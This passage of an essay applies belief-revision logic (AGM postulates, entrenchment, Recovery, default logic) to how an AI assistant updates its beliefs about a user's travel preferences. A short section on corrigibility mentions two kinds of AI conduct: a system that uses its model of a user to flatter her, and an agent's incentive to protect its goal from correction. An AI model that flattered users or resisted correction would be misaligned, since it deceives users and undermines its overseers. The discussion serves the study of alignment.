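# Belief revision as a model for updating an AI's picture of human values

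## What an AI's picture of human values is, and how it can be wrong

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. The usual examples concern plain facts, such as which country a town is in. An AI system that works for a person faces the same problem when it has to find out what that person wants, because it will get some of this wrong, and some of what it gets right will go out of date. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, lists users' feedback, corrections and changing preferences among the reasons why AI systems need a way to revise their beliefs.

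A preference is an ordering of two options by which one a person would rather have. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person served. These numbers rank every pair of outcomes and specify how much better one is than the other. Nobody can observe a person's preferences or reward function directly, so the system has to infer them.

### Evidence, and two ways of keeping it

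An AI's evidence about what people value comes from their choices, statements and corrections. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options. The better an option scores under the person's reward function, the more likely the person is to pick it. When a system shows someone two courses of action and asks which is better, those two are the options. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are everything they could have done instead, along with what they did. When someone pushes a robot's arm onto a different path, the push is evidence that the new path is better than the old one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds ratings and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also treats switching a robot off as a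 choice between the halted run and the run the robot would otherwise have completed.

A system can store what it infers about a person's values as probabilities or as accepted statements. In the first case, it assigns probabilities to many candidate reward functions (in one, a traveller cares mostly about price; in another, about comfort), and each new piece of evidence shifts probability from some of them to others. In the second, it keeps statements such as "she prefers trains to planes", as some language-model assistants do. In the experiments of *Remembered as Brief* (2026), the assistant's memory is a bulleted list of sentences about the user. In one condition, the model itself wrote the crucial sentence after the user mentioned being bad with numbers in an unrelated chat. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a more elaborate record that stores each belief about the user with its evidence,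 scope and current status. The system doesn't compute probabilities over possible users, because exact inference over long conversation histories is intractable.

The two formats have separate origins. Keeping statements goes back to AI research in the 1970s, when Jon Doyle and others built programs that recorded the reason for each belief so that they could withdraw the belief if the reason failed. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials, which sets out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. The probabilistic format grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell put forward in 2000 and which tries to infer the reward function behind someone's behaviour.

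Researchers have seldom connected belief revision with work on how AI systems learn human values. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, set out AGM-style conditions for changing a preference ordering, and they name the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) as one of several motives. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in one paragraph of *VAL-Bench*, suggest that training a model to respect AGM theory might make its values more consistent, but nobody yet has a way to detect contradiction or logical consequence inside a neural network's representations. They also study the values a model itself expresses, not its beliefs about a user. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists as an open issue how an AI should change its beliefs when it hears people's preferences,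 and whether it would use Bayesian updating at all. Anyone comparing the two traditions as ways of correcting an AI's picture of a person therefore has to work mostly from literatures that do not mention each other.

### Alice and the trains

Alice has an AI assistant that books her travel. Three times she takes the train even though a flight is cheaper. The assistant infers that she prefers trains to planes. From this it infers that she wants to cut her emissions, and from that, that she wants it to buy carbon offsets, which are payments toward reducing emissions elsewhere. Later Alice says either "I don't care about emissions" or "I had an ear infection and couldn't fly".

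Either remark should stop the assistant from buying offsets, but they affect different beliefs. If Alice does not care about emissions, the offsets lose their only support. The assistant can still believe that she prefers trains, because the bookings supported that directly, but it needs another explanation for the preference, such as comfort or the view. If she took the trains because of an ear infection, the three bookings stay on record but are no longer evidence of her preferences, so the assistant must give up everything it inferred from them. The infection does not show that Alice dislikes trains or is indifferent to the climate, so the assistant again knows nothing about her view of either.

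One retraction can pull down others because people's values support one another. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes this the basis of a method for predicting values (a word that in this usage covers desires and preferences as well). A woman called Miriam gets a flu shot. An observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. The inference also runs the other way, from her wish to avoid the flu to the shot. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

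$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

In its simple form, and with the terms rearranged, the impact of $o$ on an outcome $x$ is

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = [V(x) - V(\neg x)] \cdot [P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)]$$

where $P$ stands for the person's own probabilities. De Font-Reaulx uses the formula to predict values, but it serves equally well for withdrawing them. Let $o$ be buying offsets and $x$ be lower emissions. Suppose Alice rates lower emissions 10 points above the alternative and thinks that offsets raise their chance from 0.3 to 0.7. The offsets are then worth 4 points to her. If she does not care about emissions, the first bracket is zero and so is the value of the offsets, while the train keeps whatever value it has for other reasons. The formula also exposes a weakness in the assistant's last step. Alice may care a great deal about emissions and think offsets a sham,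 in which case the second bracket is zero and she does not want them either.

A bare reward function loses this structure. It can record that Alice values trains and that she values low emissions, but not that she values trains *because of* their low emissions. De Font-Reaulx proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram of which outcomes a person expects to affect which, with probabilities attached. A probabilistic system can therefore record reasons, as a logical one can, if its builders include the links. A list of accepted statements with no record of where each came from would leave the assistant as helpless as a bare reward function would when Alice mentions her ear.

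### Are preferences enough?

Some critics hold that a perfect record of Alice's preferences would still miss her values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as beauty, health or honesty, which both describe and judge, and that a preference records only the result of this process. Values also don't always trade off against one another. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a rich country without political freedom may find the options neither better, worse nor equal, and a single number for each option can't represent that.

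Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh one consideration against another, such as travel planning. By that standard, the assistant's first inference is reasonable, because people routinely trade an hour against a fare. Its second is not, because a commitment to cutting emissions would also affect Alice's heating, diet and savings, and three train tickets are little evidence about any of these. As part of the remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to existing logics of argument, preference and duty. They see the remaining work largely as connecting these logics with probability theory and machine learning.

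Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% never define or describe values, 82% use preferences in their place, and 87% rely on maximising utility. They also found that 53% treat values as static, but their annotators agreed on that question only about half the time, so that figure is weak evidence. The sample also started from four well-known papers, most of them about training models on human feedback, and papers on that method naturally discuss preferences because it learns from people's comparisons of outputs.

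In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish short-term wants, goals that serve as means, long-standing commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Alice's taste for trains could be any of these, and which one it is affects how readily an assistant should revise it. They add that people partly form their preferences during interaction. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its mortality rate, although the odds were identical. An assistant that asks Alice whether she would like offsets may help to create the wish it then records. Whether it records that wish as a probability or as an accepted statement, the record alone doesn't show that this has happened.

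### Four reasons to change the picture

| Reason | What the assistant hears | What was true of Alice | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inference was wrong | "I've never cared about emissions. I like the view." | She preferred trains, for another reason | The beliefs about emissions and offsets go; the one about trains stays |
| Its evidence was explained away | "I had an ear infection and couldn't fly." | The bookings do not show | All three conclusions lose their support |
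| The person changed | "I don't care about emissions any more." | The old picture was right at the time | The picture of the present, and not that of the past |
| Those in charge set a new objective | Her employer, which runs the assistant: "Book the cheapest fare." | She wants what she wanted before | What the assistant aims at |

If Alice says "I don't care about emissions" without "never" or "any more", the assistant can't tell from that sentence whether it inferred her values wrongly or her values changed. It should stop buying offsets in either case. But if she never cared, the method it used to infer her values from her bookings is suspect, and so are the other conclusions it reached that way. If she has stopped caring, the method was sound and those conclusions can stand.

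People's interests shift. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) draws on a million records of real users' engagement. Of 1,554 sustained histories of interest in some category, 77% showed repeated re-engagement and 13% faded. Engagement is a rough guide to interest, since someone who stops reading about trains may have already booked the trip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate two kinds of change that engagement records do not distinguish. In the first, a person may learn something, such as that night trains ruin their sleep, and a system can then aim at what the person would want when fully informed. In the second, the person's values may drift, or they may decide to live differently. The later values are then no better informed than the earlier ones, and more information will not settle which of them the system should serve.

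Unlike the other three, a new objective need not tell the assistant anything about Alice. *HabitusMem* allows for a similar case by distinguishing a belief that a later preference has replaced from one that the user has asked the assistant to stop using. The second kind may still be true, since Alice can say "leave my emissions out of it" and still care about them as much as ever.

### The picture and the system's own goals

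An AI's picture of what Alice wants is a set of beliefs, whereas its goal is what it acts to bring about. The picture guides everything the system does only if its goal is to give Alice what she wants, as de Font-Reaulx assumes it is. A system rewarded in training for winning approval could use an accurate picture of Alice to flatter her, and a more accurate picture would only make it better at doing so.

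*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three reasons for changing an AI agent's goal: its developers specified the goal wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or the developers now want something else. These resemble the reasons for changing an AI's picture of Alice. The one major difference is that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive to protect it, since an agent is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer pursues. A mistaken belief about train travel doesn't create such an incentive by itself.

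Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let the people responsible for it correct it, change its objective or shut it down, without working against them. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the notion. Their abstract, which appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2014), says that a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents corrigibility as an alternative to writing down all of human morality, because a system that stays open to correction does not need a complete account of values from the outset.

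AI companies now use the term for their own products. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to work out users' immediate desires, deeper goals and unstated standards. On oversight, however, Anthropic's official decision-making takes precedence over any user. The model may openly object to a correction but may not lie or sabotage to prevent it. A system could therefore believe what Alice says about herself without accepting correction from those in charge, or accept correction without believing her.

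### Three tests

We can use three tests to compare the logical and probabilistic ways of changing an AI's picture of a person. The first is stability. A stable method withdraws only the beliefs that depended on a mistake. With such a method, Alice's remark about emissions does not also erase the AI's belief that she prefers window seats, and one stray comment does not overturn years of consistent evidence.

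The second is how the assistant handles changed objectives. When the employer asks for the cheapest fare, the assistant should follow that instruction without concluding that Alice has stopped liking trains. It should be able to return to her preferences if the employer drops the instruction.

The third is corrigibility. The system should accept a correction from the people responsible for it even when its own evidence suggests the correction is wrong, and it should have nothing to gain by preventing one. After three bookings, the assistant has little reason to doubt what Alice says about herself, but after three thousand, a system that only weighs evidence could conclude that she is mistaken.

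## AGM theory: removing and replacing accepted statements

AGM theory describes an agent that accepts a statement, rejects it or suspends judgment, with no degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory grew partly out of work by two of its founders, Alchourrón and Makinson, on changes in legal codes. The central difficulty arises when a legislature wants to abolish a duty. Striking out the sentence that imposes it may not be enough, because the remaining sentences may together still imply the duty. Similarly, if an assistant removes a belief about Alice, its remaining beliefs may still imply it.

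### Expansion, contraction and revision

The theory uses a belief set $K$ to represent the statements an agent accepts. This set contains all its own logical consequences, so $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$, where $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ is everything that follows from a set of statements $A$. The agent can change $K$ in three ways.

Expansion adds a statement $p$ and removes nothing: $K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$. If Alice mentions that she likes window seats, and the assistant has no view on that, expansion is enough. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ and whatever else must be removed so that $p$ no longer follows. Contraction is the right operation for her ear infection, because the assistant should stop believing that she prefers trains without coming to believe that she doesn't. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever must be removed to keep the result consistent. Revision is needed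 for "I don't care about emissions" because it contradicts something the assistant accepts.

The definition of expansion determines a single result, but contraction and revision usually have several possible results. AGM theory narrows these with postulates. Revision has six basic postulates and two supplementary ones, the last two in the table.

| Postulate | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
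| Closure | The agent accepts everything that follows from its new beliefs | $K * p = \mathrm{Cn}(K * p)$ |
| Success | The agent accepts the input | $p \in K * p$ |
| Inclusion | The agent adds nothing except the input and what follows from it together with the old beliefs | $K * p \subseteq K + p$ |
| Vacuity | If the input is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives nothing up | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K * p = K + p$ |
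| Consistency | The new beliefs are consistent unless the input contradicts itself | $K * p$ is consistent if $p$ is consistent |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect | If $p \leftrightarrow q \in \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $K * p = K * q$ |
| Superexpansion | Revising by "$p$ and $q$" yields nothing beyond what revising by $p$ and then adding $q$ would yield | $K * (p \wedge q) \subseteq (K * p) + q$ |
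| Subexpansion | If $q$ is compatible with the result of revising by $p$, then revising by "$p$ and $q$" also yields no less | If $\neg q \notin K * p$, then $(K * p) + q \subseteq K * (p \wedge q)$ |

The supplementary postulates deal with inputs that have two parts. If Alice says "I don't care about emissions, and I like the view", the assistant should end up with the same beliefs as if it had revised by the first part and then simply added the second, provided the second part doesn't conflict with its beliefs after that revision.

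Success is the most disputed of the six basic postulates, since an agent may have good grounds to disbelieve what it hears, and later theorists have designed operations that reject an input or accept only part of it. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* describes an apparent counterexample to Vacuity, a postulate that looks harmless. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so she gives up her beliefs about those two and keeps the one about Satie. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This is compatible with everything she now believes, so under Vacuity she must keep "Satie is French" and conclude that all three were French. It seems just as reasonable for her to drop that belief and wonder whether all three were Italian. Her belief set gives her no reason to take that possibility seriously, because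 it doesn't record that she once believed Verdi was Italian.

### Working out what has to go

Let $t$ stand for "Alice prefers trains", $e$ for "she wants to cut her emissions" and $o$ for "she wants offsets". Suppose the assistant keeps a belief base, a short list of statements that it holds in their own right:

$$A = \{t,\; t \to e,\; e \to o\}$$

The assistant accepts $e$ and $o$ only because they follow from the list. Alice then says she does not care about emissions, so the assistant must revise by $\neg e$.

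The standard way to revise a set of accepted statements, called the Levi identity after the philosopher Isaac Levi, is to contract the set by the negation of the input and then add the input.

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Here the assistant must contract by $e$ and then add $\neg e$. It can't just delete $e$, which isn't on the list. It has to find the largest parts of the list that do not imply $e$. Logicians call these parts remainders, and the collection of them is the remainder set $A \bot e$. There are two:

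$$A \bot e = \{\,\{t,\; e \to o\},\;\; \{t \to e,\; e \to o\}\,\}$$

A selection function $\gamma$ then picks the best remainder, or several if they tie, and the assistant keeps what the selected remainders have in common. This is partial meet contraction:

$$A \div e = \bigcap \gamma(A \bot e)$$

Three bookings support $t$, whereas $t \to e$ is a guess about Alice's motives. If the assistant therefore selects the remainder that contains $t$, it ends up with $\{t,\; e \to o,\; \neg e\}$, from which neither $o$ nor $\neg o$ follows. The assistant stops buying offsets, still books trains, and has no opinion on whether Alice might want offsets for some other reason. The link $e \to o$ stays on the list and would apply again if she later said that she does care about emissions.

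If the assistant selected the other remainder, it would hold $\{t \to e,\; e \to o,\; \neg e\}$, which implies $\neg t$. It would then conclude that Alice does *not* prefer trains, rather than merely having no view on the matter, although her remark had nothing to do with trains.

If the assistant can't choose between $t$ and $t \to e$, partial meet contraction drops both. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objects that this is rarely rational, because someone with two equally good options should take one of them, and what the two have in common is usually worse than either. The objection is fair if the aim is to hold as many valuable beliefs as possible. But an assistant that picked at random could conclude $\neg t$ without good reason. Dropping both statements leaves $t$ undecided, so the assistant can recognize that it has to ask.

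Kernel contraction instead starts from the statements that imply $e$. A kernel of $e$ is a set of statements that implies $e$ although no smaller part of it does. The base $A$ contains exactly one, $\{t,\; t \to e\}$, since $e \to o$ does not help to imply $e$. An incision function picks at least one statement from every kernel, and the assistant deletes those statements. Suppose the assistant also believed that Alice gives to a climate charity ($d$) and that people who do so want to cut their emissions ($d \to e$). Then $\{d,\; d \to e\}$ would be another kernel, and an assistant that dropped only $t \to e$ would still believe $e$ because of the donations. Every partial meet contraction of a belief base is also a kernel contraction, but kernel contraction allows some results that partial meet contraction does not.

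Both methods keep Alice's preference for window seats. It belongs to no kernel of $e$, so no incision function can select it, and every remainder contains it. On a belief base, both methods therefore pass the part of the stability test that requires unrelated beliefs to be kept.

### The same remark and a closed belief set

The original AGM theory works on the belief set, where the outcome is less certain. The closure of $A$ equals the closure of $\{t,\; e,\; o\}$, so once the assistant has drawn all the consequences, nothing shows that $o$ depended on $e$. If these three are the only basic statements in the language, the belief set has four remainders that do not imply $e$.

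| What the remainder keeps | What the assistant believes after adding $\neg e$ |
|---|---|
| $t$ and $o$ | Alice prefers trains and wants offsets anyway |
| $t$ and $e \leftrightarrow o$ | She prefers trains and does not want offsets |
| $o$ and $t \leftrightarrow e$ | She does not prefer trains but wants offsets |
| $t \leftrightarrow e$ and $e \leftrightarrow o$ | She neither prefers trains nor wants offsets |

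A selection function that picks only the remainder with $t$ and $o$ satisfies all the postulates, but the assistant still buys offsets for someone who has just said she doesn't care about emissions. A function that picks both remainders containing $t$ gives $\mathrm{Cn}(\{t,\; e \to o\})$ before the assistant adds $\neg e$, the same outcome as the belief base.

Both extremes are bad. In maxichoice contraction, the assistant keeps a single remainder. Doyle points out that an agent that revises this way by something it used to disbelieve comes to accept or reject every statement in the language. Alice's remark about emissions would lead the assistant to a firm belief about whether she likes jazz. In full meet contraction, the assistant keeps only what all the remainders have in common, and revising this way leaves it with nothing except $\neg e$ and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia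 of Philosophy notes that an operation which forgets this much still satisfies the AGM postulates for revision. The postulates therefore do not guarantee stability. Rohit Parikh proposed an additional requirement that does more to protect it. The belief set is split into parts that share no vocabulary, and revision leaves alone any part unrelated to the input.

Two belief bases can have the same closure and still behave differently. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's contains the first, plus the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. An assistant that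 stored $\{t,\; e,\; o\}$ as a flat list would behave like Abe and go on buying offsets.

People who prefer closed belief sets can account for the difference by giving Abe and Bob different selection functions. But someone then has to build into those functions the information about which beliefs depend on which others.

### Entrenchment and spheres

A selection function can be quite disorderly, favouring trains in one contraction and ignoring them in the next. Gärdenfors proposed to bring order by ranking statements by entrenchment, meaning how reluctantly the agent would give them up. Write $p \le q$ if $q$ is at least as entrenched as $p$, and $p < q$ if it is more so. A ranking has to meet five conditions:

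- Transitivity: $p \le r$ whenever $p \le q$ and $q \le r$.
- Dominance: a statement is at least as entrenched as anything that implies it, so $p \le q$ whenever $q$ follows from $p$, because an agent can't give up $q$ and keep $p$.
- Conjunctiveness: $p \le p \wedge q$ or $q \le p \wedge q$. Together with Dominance, this puts a conjunction level with its weaker half.
- Minimality: if the belief set is consistent, the statements outside it, and no others, are at the bottom.
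- Maximality: only logical truths are at the top.

The ranking then determines what survives. Unless $p$ is a logical truth, which no agent can give up,

$$q \in K \div p \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q \in K \text{ and } p < p \vee q$$

For Alice's offsets the condition is $e < e \vee o$. The disjunction is equivalent to $\neg e \to o$, which means that if she doesn't want to cut her emissions, she still wants offsets. The assistant therefore keeps the belief about offsets only if it is surer of this conditional than of $e$. If it inferred $o$ from $e$ alone, it has no reason to be surer, and it drops $o$ if it ranks the two equally. If Alice had once mentioned that her employer requires offsets on every trip and that she wants to comply, the disjunction would have independent support, and the assistant should keep $o$.

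The conditions also fix how firmly the assistant can hold $e$. Suppose the assistant ranks the guess $t \to e$ below $t$. Since $e$ follows from $t$ and the guess together, $e$ can't rank lower than the guess, which is the weaker of the two. Since $e$ implies $t \to e$, $e$ can't rank higher than the guess either. So the assistant holds its conclusion about emissions exactly as firmly as the guess that produced it, and gives up that conclusion before $t$.

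In *Belief Revision I*, Huber (2013) gives the matching rule for revision, under which revising by $p$ means keeping every statement more entrenched than $\neg p$, adding $p$, and drawing the consequences. In Huber's example, Sophia believes, in increasing order of entrenchment, that Wednesday will be sunny, that Tuesday will be wet, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. When a forecast predicts rain for both days, she gives up only her belief that Wednesday will be sunny. The rule gives her a new belief set but no new entrenchment ranking, so she can't use it for a further revision.

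Adam Grove gave the theory a geometrical form in 1988. His model arranges all possible worlds, the complete ways things might be, in nested spheres. The worlds that fit the agent's beliefs are at the centre, and each larger sphere adds worlds the agent finds less plausible. To revise by $p$, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where $p$ is true, and believes whatever holds in all the $p$-worlds in that sphere. To contract by $p$, it expands the centre to include the nearest worlds where $p$ is false.

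With three statements there are eight possible worlds. The assistant starts at the one where Alice prefers trains, wants to cut her emissions and wants offsets. If she wants offsets in all of the nearest worlds where she doesn't care about emissions, the assistant keeps $o$. If she wants them in none of those worlds, it accepts $\neg o$, and if she wants them in only some, it suspends judgment.

### What the representation theorems prove

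Contraction has postulates of its own. The result must be closed under logical consequence, contain nothing new ($K \div p \subseteq K$), and leave out $p$ unless $p$ is a logical truth. If the agent did not believe $p$, nothing changes, and logically equivalent statements have the same effect. The sixth basic postulate, Recovery, is $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$. Two supplementary postulates govern conjunctions. Whatever survives contraction by $p$ and also survives contraction by $q$ must survive contraction by both at once:

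$$(K \div p) \cap (K \div q) \subseteq K \div (p \wedge q)$$

And if contracting by $p \wedge q$ costs the agent $p$, then it must cost everything that contracting by $p$ alone would have cost:

$$\text{If } p \notin K \div (p \wedge q), \text{ then } K \div (p \wedge q) \subseteq K \div p$$

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, proved that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. They also proved that such an operation satisfies all eight postulates if and only if its selection function always picks the best remainders according to some transitive ranking. Later work proved that contraction by entrenchment and contraction by spheres produce exactly this second class of operations. The Levi identity extends these correspondences to revision. Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2026),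 in *Belief Revision Theory*, used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove all the theorems in the 1985 paper.

Each of these theorems shows that two descriptions fit the same operations. If a programmer builds an assistant around an entrenchment ranking, its operations will satisfy all eight postulates, and some ranking can produce any operation that satisfies all eight. The theorems do not settle whether anyone should want the postulates, but Lin suggests they can help answer that question. If people find the postulates plausible, and independently find it plausible that a rational agent would choose among remainders in this way, then, by the theorem, both judgments are evidence for the same theory. But Lin also notes that it is unclear how the plausibility of a procedure would support a claim about rationality.

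### Recovery, and preferences that come back by accident

Under Recovery, an agent that gives up $p$ and later accepts it again gets back everything it lost. This is often right. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* describes someone who thinks they have enough money for the movies, realises that their wallet is at home, and then finds a twenty in a pocket. They believe again that they have enough money, and they may as well return to any plans that went with that belief.

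Two well-known cases count against Recovery. In the first, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. If a reliable source later reports that she did have a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. In the second case, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. New information leads them to give up the belief that he is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, so Recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

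An assistant's beliefs about Alice could change in the same way as the beliefs about George. Suppose the assistant believes that she wants to cut her emissions ($e$) and therefore that she cares about the environment in some way ($g$). Alice objects that she has never told it that she cares about the environment. The assistant withdraws $g$ without accepting the opposite, so it must also withdraw $e$. Months later she says she has joined a beach clean-up because litter in the sea upsets her. That implies $g$, and under Recovery the assistant again believes that she wants to cut her emissions and wants offsets. It starts buying offsets again, although it has learned nothing new about her views on emissions or offsets.

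*On the Logic of Theory Change* (Fermé, 1998) traces such results to conditionals that survive contraction. Let $B$ be any remainder, meaning a subset of the belief set that does not imply $g$ but would if any other belief from the set were added. If adding $g \to o$ to $B$ made $g$ follow, then $B$ would already imply $(g \to o) \to g$, which in classical logic implies $g$. So adding $g \to o$ cannot make $g$ follow, and $B$ must already contain it. This holds for every remainder, so "If she cares about the environment, she wants offsets" survives the contraction, and when $g$ returns, so does $o$.

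Recovery does much less harm when Alice contradicts a belief outright. Fermé restates an earlier result that a contraction satisfying only the other five basic postulates still yields, through the Levi identity, a revision that satisfies all six basic postulates for revision. If the assistant contracts by $e$ and adds $\neg e$, the leftover conditionals of the form $e \to y$ follow from $\neg e$ anyway, so whether the contraction kept them makes no difference. Recovery causes trouble when a person withdraws the grounds for a preference without adding anything, as Alice does when she mentions her ear infection.

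*Recovery Recovered* (2000) defends the postulate by arguing that critics misdescribe what the agent gives up. On this account, the reader of the novel gives up both "Cleopatra had a child" and conditionals such as "if she had a son, she had a daughter". Without these conditionals, relearning that she had a child does not restore the belief that she had a son and a daughter. The defence works, but to use it an assistant would have to know which conditionals came from the discredited source. Makinson, reviewing the paper, attributed the discrepancy to AGM's use of bare sets of propositions, with no record of how the agent acquired or justified them.

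A belief base keeps some of those traces, and Recovery fails for it. The assistant can withdraw $g$ from the base $\{t,\; t \to e,\; e \to o\}$ by deleting $t \to e$. When Alice joins the clean-up, the assistant regains $g$ and nothing else, because the base contains no conditional leading from $g$ back to $e$.

Nobody has found an equally good repair for belief sets. One idea was to require only that any statement the agent gives up must have helped in some way to imply $p$. This seems weaker than Recovery, but for belief sets it entails Recovery when combined with other basic postulates. Another idea, severe withdrawal, was to keep $q$ only if $q$ itself is more entrenched than $p$. This avoids Recovery but has the serious drawback that, given any two beliefs that are not logical truths, contracting by at least one of them removes the other. If an assistant believes that Alice likes window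 seats and that she likes trains, there is at least one of these beliefs it cannot give up without losing the other. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for Recovery has won wide acceptance.

### Perfect reasoners and missing rankings

A belief set contains everything that follows from what the agent believes, including "Alice prefers trains or Charles Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". No person or program has worked out all of these consequences. Levi answered that a belief set describes what an agent is *committed* to believing, whether or not the agent has noticed. This is a good answer if AGM theory is a standard for judging an assistant from outside. By that standard, an assistant that holds $t$ and $t \to e$ but denies $e$ has made an error, even if the program never inferred $e$ from the first two.

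The answer is less useful to someone writing the program. A belief base makes the list of accepted statements finite, but the program must still work out what follows from them. Almeida and Casals classify AGM revision as co-NP-complete in the worst case, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Doyle suggests that a practical system might remove only the contradictions that are easy to find.

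Lin raises a different problem about idealisation. An agent believes $A$, learns $B$, and for no good reason switches from $A$ to $\neg A$. Later it learns $C$, which is compatible with everything it now believes. Vacuity requires it to keep $\neg A$, but if it remembers its mistake, it would do better to go back to $A$. Lin concludes that the postulates can't be used to determine what is rational now for an agent with a flawed past. Most of the literature instead treats them as a description of perfect rationality, but Lin says this view still requires an explanation of how a theory of flawless agents applies to flawed ones. The same problem arises for a deployed assistant that has already mishandled a correction.

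The other main objection is that AGM theory requires a ranking of beliefs but does not provide one. Gärdenfors's guideline was to keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power, so that a scientist gives up a single observation before a law of nature. In Alice's case, this guideline would wrongly favor the guess about her motives over the fact that she prefers trains, because the guess explains more. Doyle lists other grounds for preferring one belief to another: it is more specific, more recent, longer established, more probable, or comes from a higher authority. Each covers only some pairs of beliefs, and they can conflict. Doyle proves that no way of combining such partial rankings meets every reasonable condition, a result closely related to the impossibility theorems about voting.

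Ranking the statements in a belief base, as Bernhard Nebel proposed, is easier to program, but a strict ranking can sacrifice too much total value. Doyle imagines an agent that holds 1,001 statements of nearly equal value and must give up either the top one or all the others. A method that prioritizes the most valuable statement will keep that one and discard the other 1,000.

Doyle instead treats revision as an ordinary choice, guided by whatever preferences among beliefs the agent has, and accepts that several outcomes may be equally good. This approach shows that the postulates assume an agent that always prefers believing more to believing less. With that preference, an agent's contractions satisfy all eight postulates, but without it they can violate five. An assistant that spends Alice's money based on its beliefs about her has good reason not to share that preference, since a false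 belief that she wants offsets costs her more than having no belief about them.

Almeida and Casals still find limited guidance on how to obtain a ranking from users, data or experts. The builders of Alice's assistant could rank her statements about herself first, then what her choices directly support, and last the system's guesses about why she made those choices. This ranking is enough to keep the statement about trains and drop the one about offsets, but it depends on the builders' judgment of the evidence, and other rankings would also satisfy the postulates.

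## Default inferences about preferences, and what defeats them

AGM theory starts from the beliefs the assistant already has, so it does not explain why three train bookings should lead anyone to believe that Alice prefers trains. The bookings don't prove it, since she could have had other reasons each time. The assistant relies on a rule of thumb that people who keep paying extra for something usually prefer it, and it keeps the conclusion only until it learns of a reason to doubt it.

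Classical logic has no room for such conclusions because it is monotonic. If a statement $p$ follows from premises $\Gamma$, it still follows when more premises $\Delta$ arrive:

$$\text{If } \Gamma \vdash p, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash p$$

In a non-monotonic logic, adding premises can remove a conclusion. For example, "She prefers trains" follows from the three bookings, but no longer follows once we add the premise that she had an ear infection.

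### Reiter's default logic

In 1980 Ray Reiter proposed adding rules called defaults to classical logic. A default has the form $(\gamma : \theta)/\tau$. If the agent accepts the prerequisite $\gamma$, and the justification $\theta$ is consistent with everything it accepts, it may conclude $\tau$. In a normal default, $\theta$ and $\tau$ are the same statement. The assistant's rule of thumb is a normal default. If someone repeatedly picks $x$ over a cheaper $y$, the assistant concludes that she prefers $x$, unless this is inconsistent with what it accepts.

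$$\frac{\text{Picks}(a,x,y) \;:\; \text{Prefers}(a,x,y)}{\text{Prefers}(a,x,y)}$$

Let $b$ stand for Alice's three bookings, and let $t$, $e$ and $o$ again stand for her preferring trains, wanting to cut her emissions and wanting offsets. The assistant has three defaults: $(b:t)/t$, $(t:e)/e$ and $(e:o)/o$.

A set of conclusions that the facts and defaults support is called an extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines an extension $S$ in stages, starting from the facts $\Gamma$:

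$$S_0 = \Gamma, \qquad S_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cn}(S_i) \cup \{\tau \mid (\gamma:\theta)/\tau \text{ is a default},\; \gamma \in S_i,\; \neg\theta \notin S\}$$

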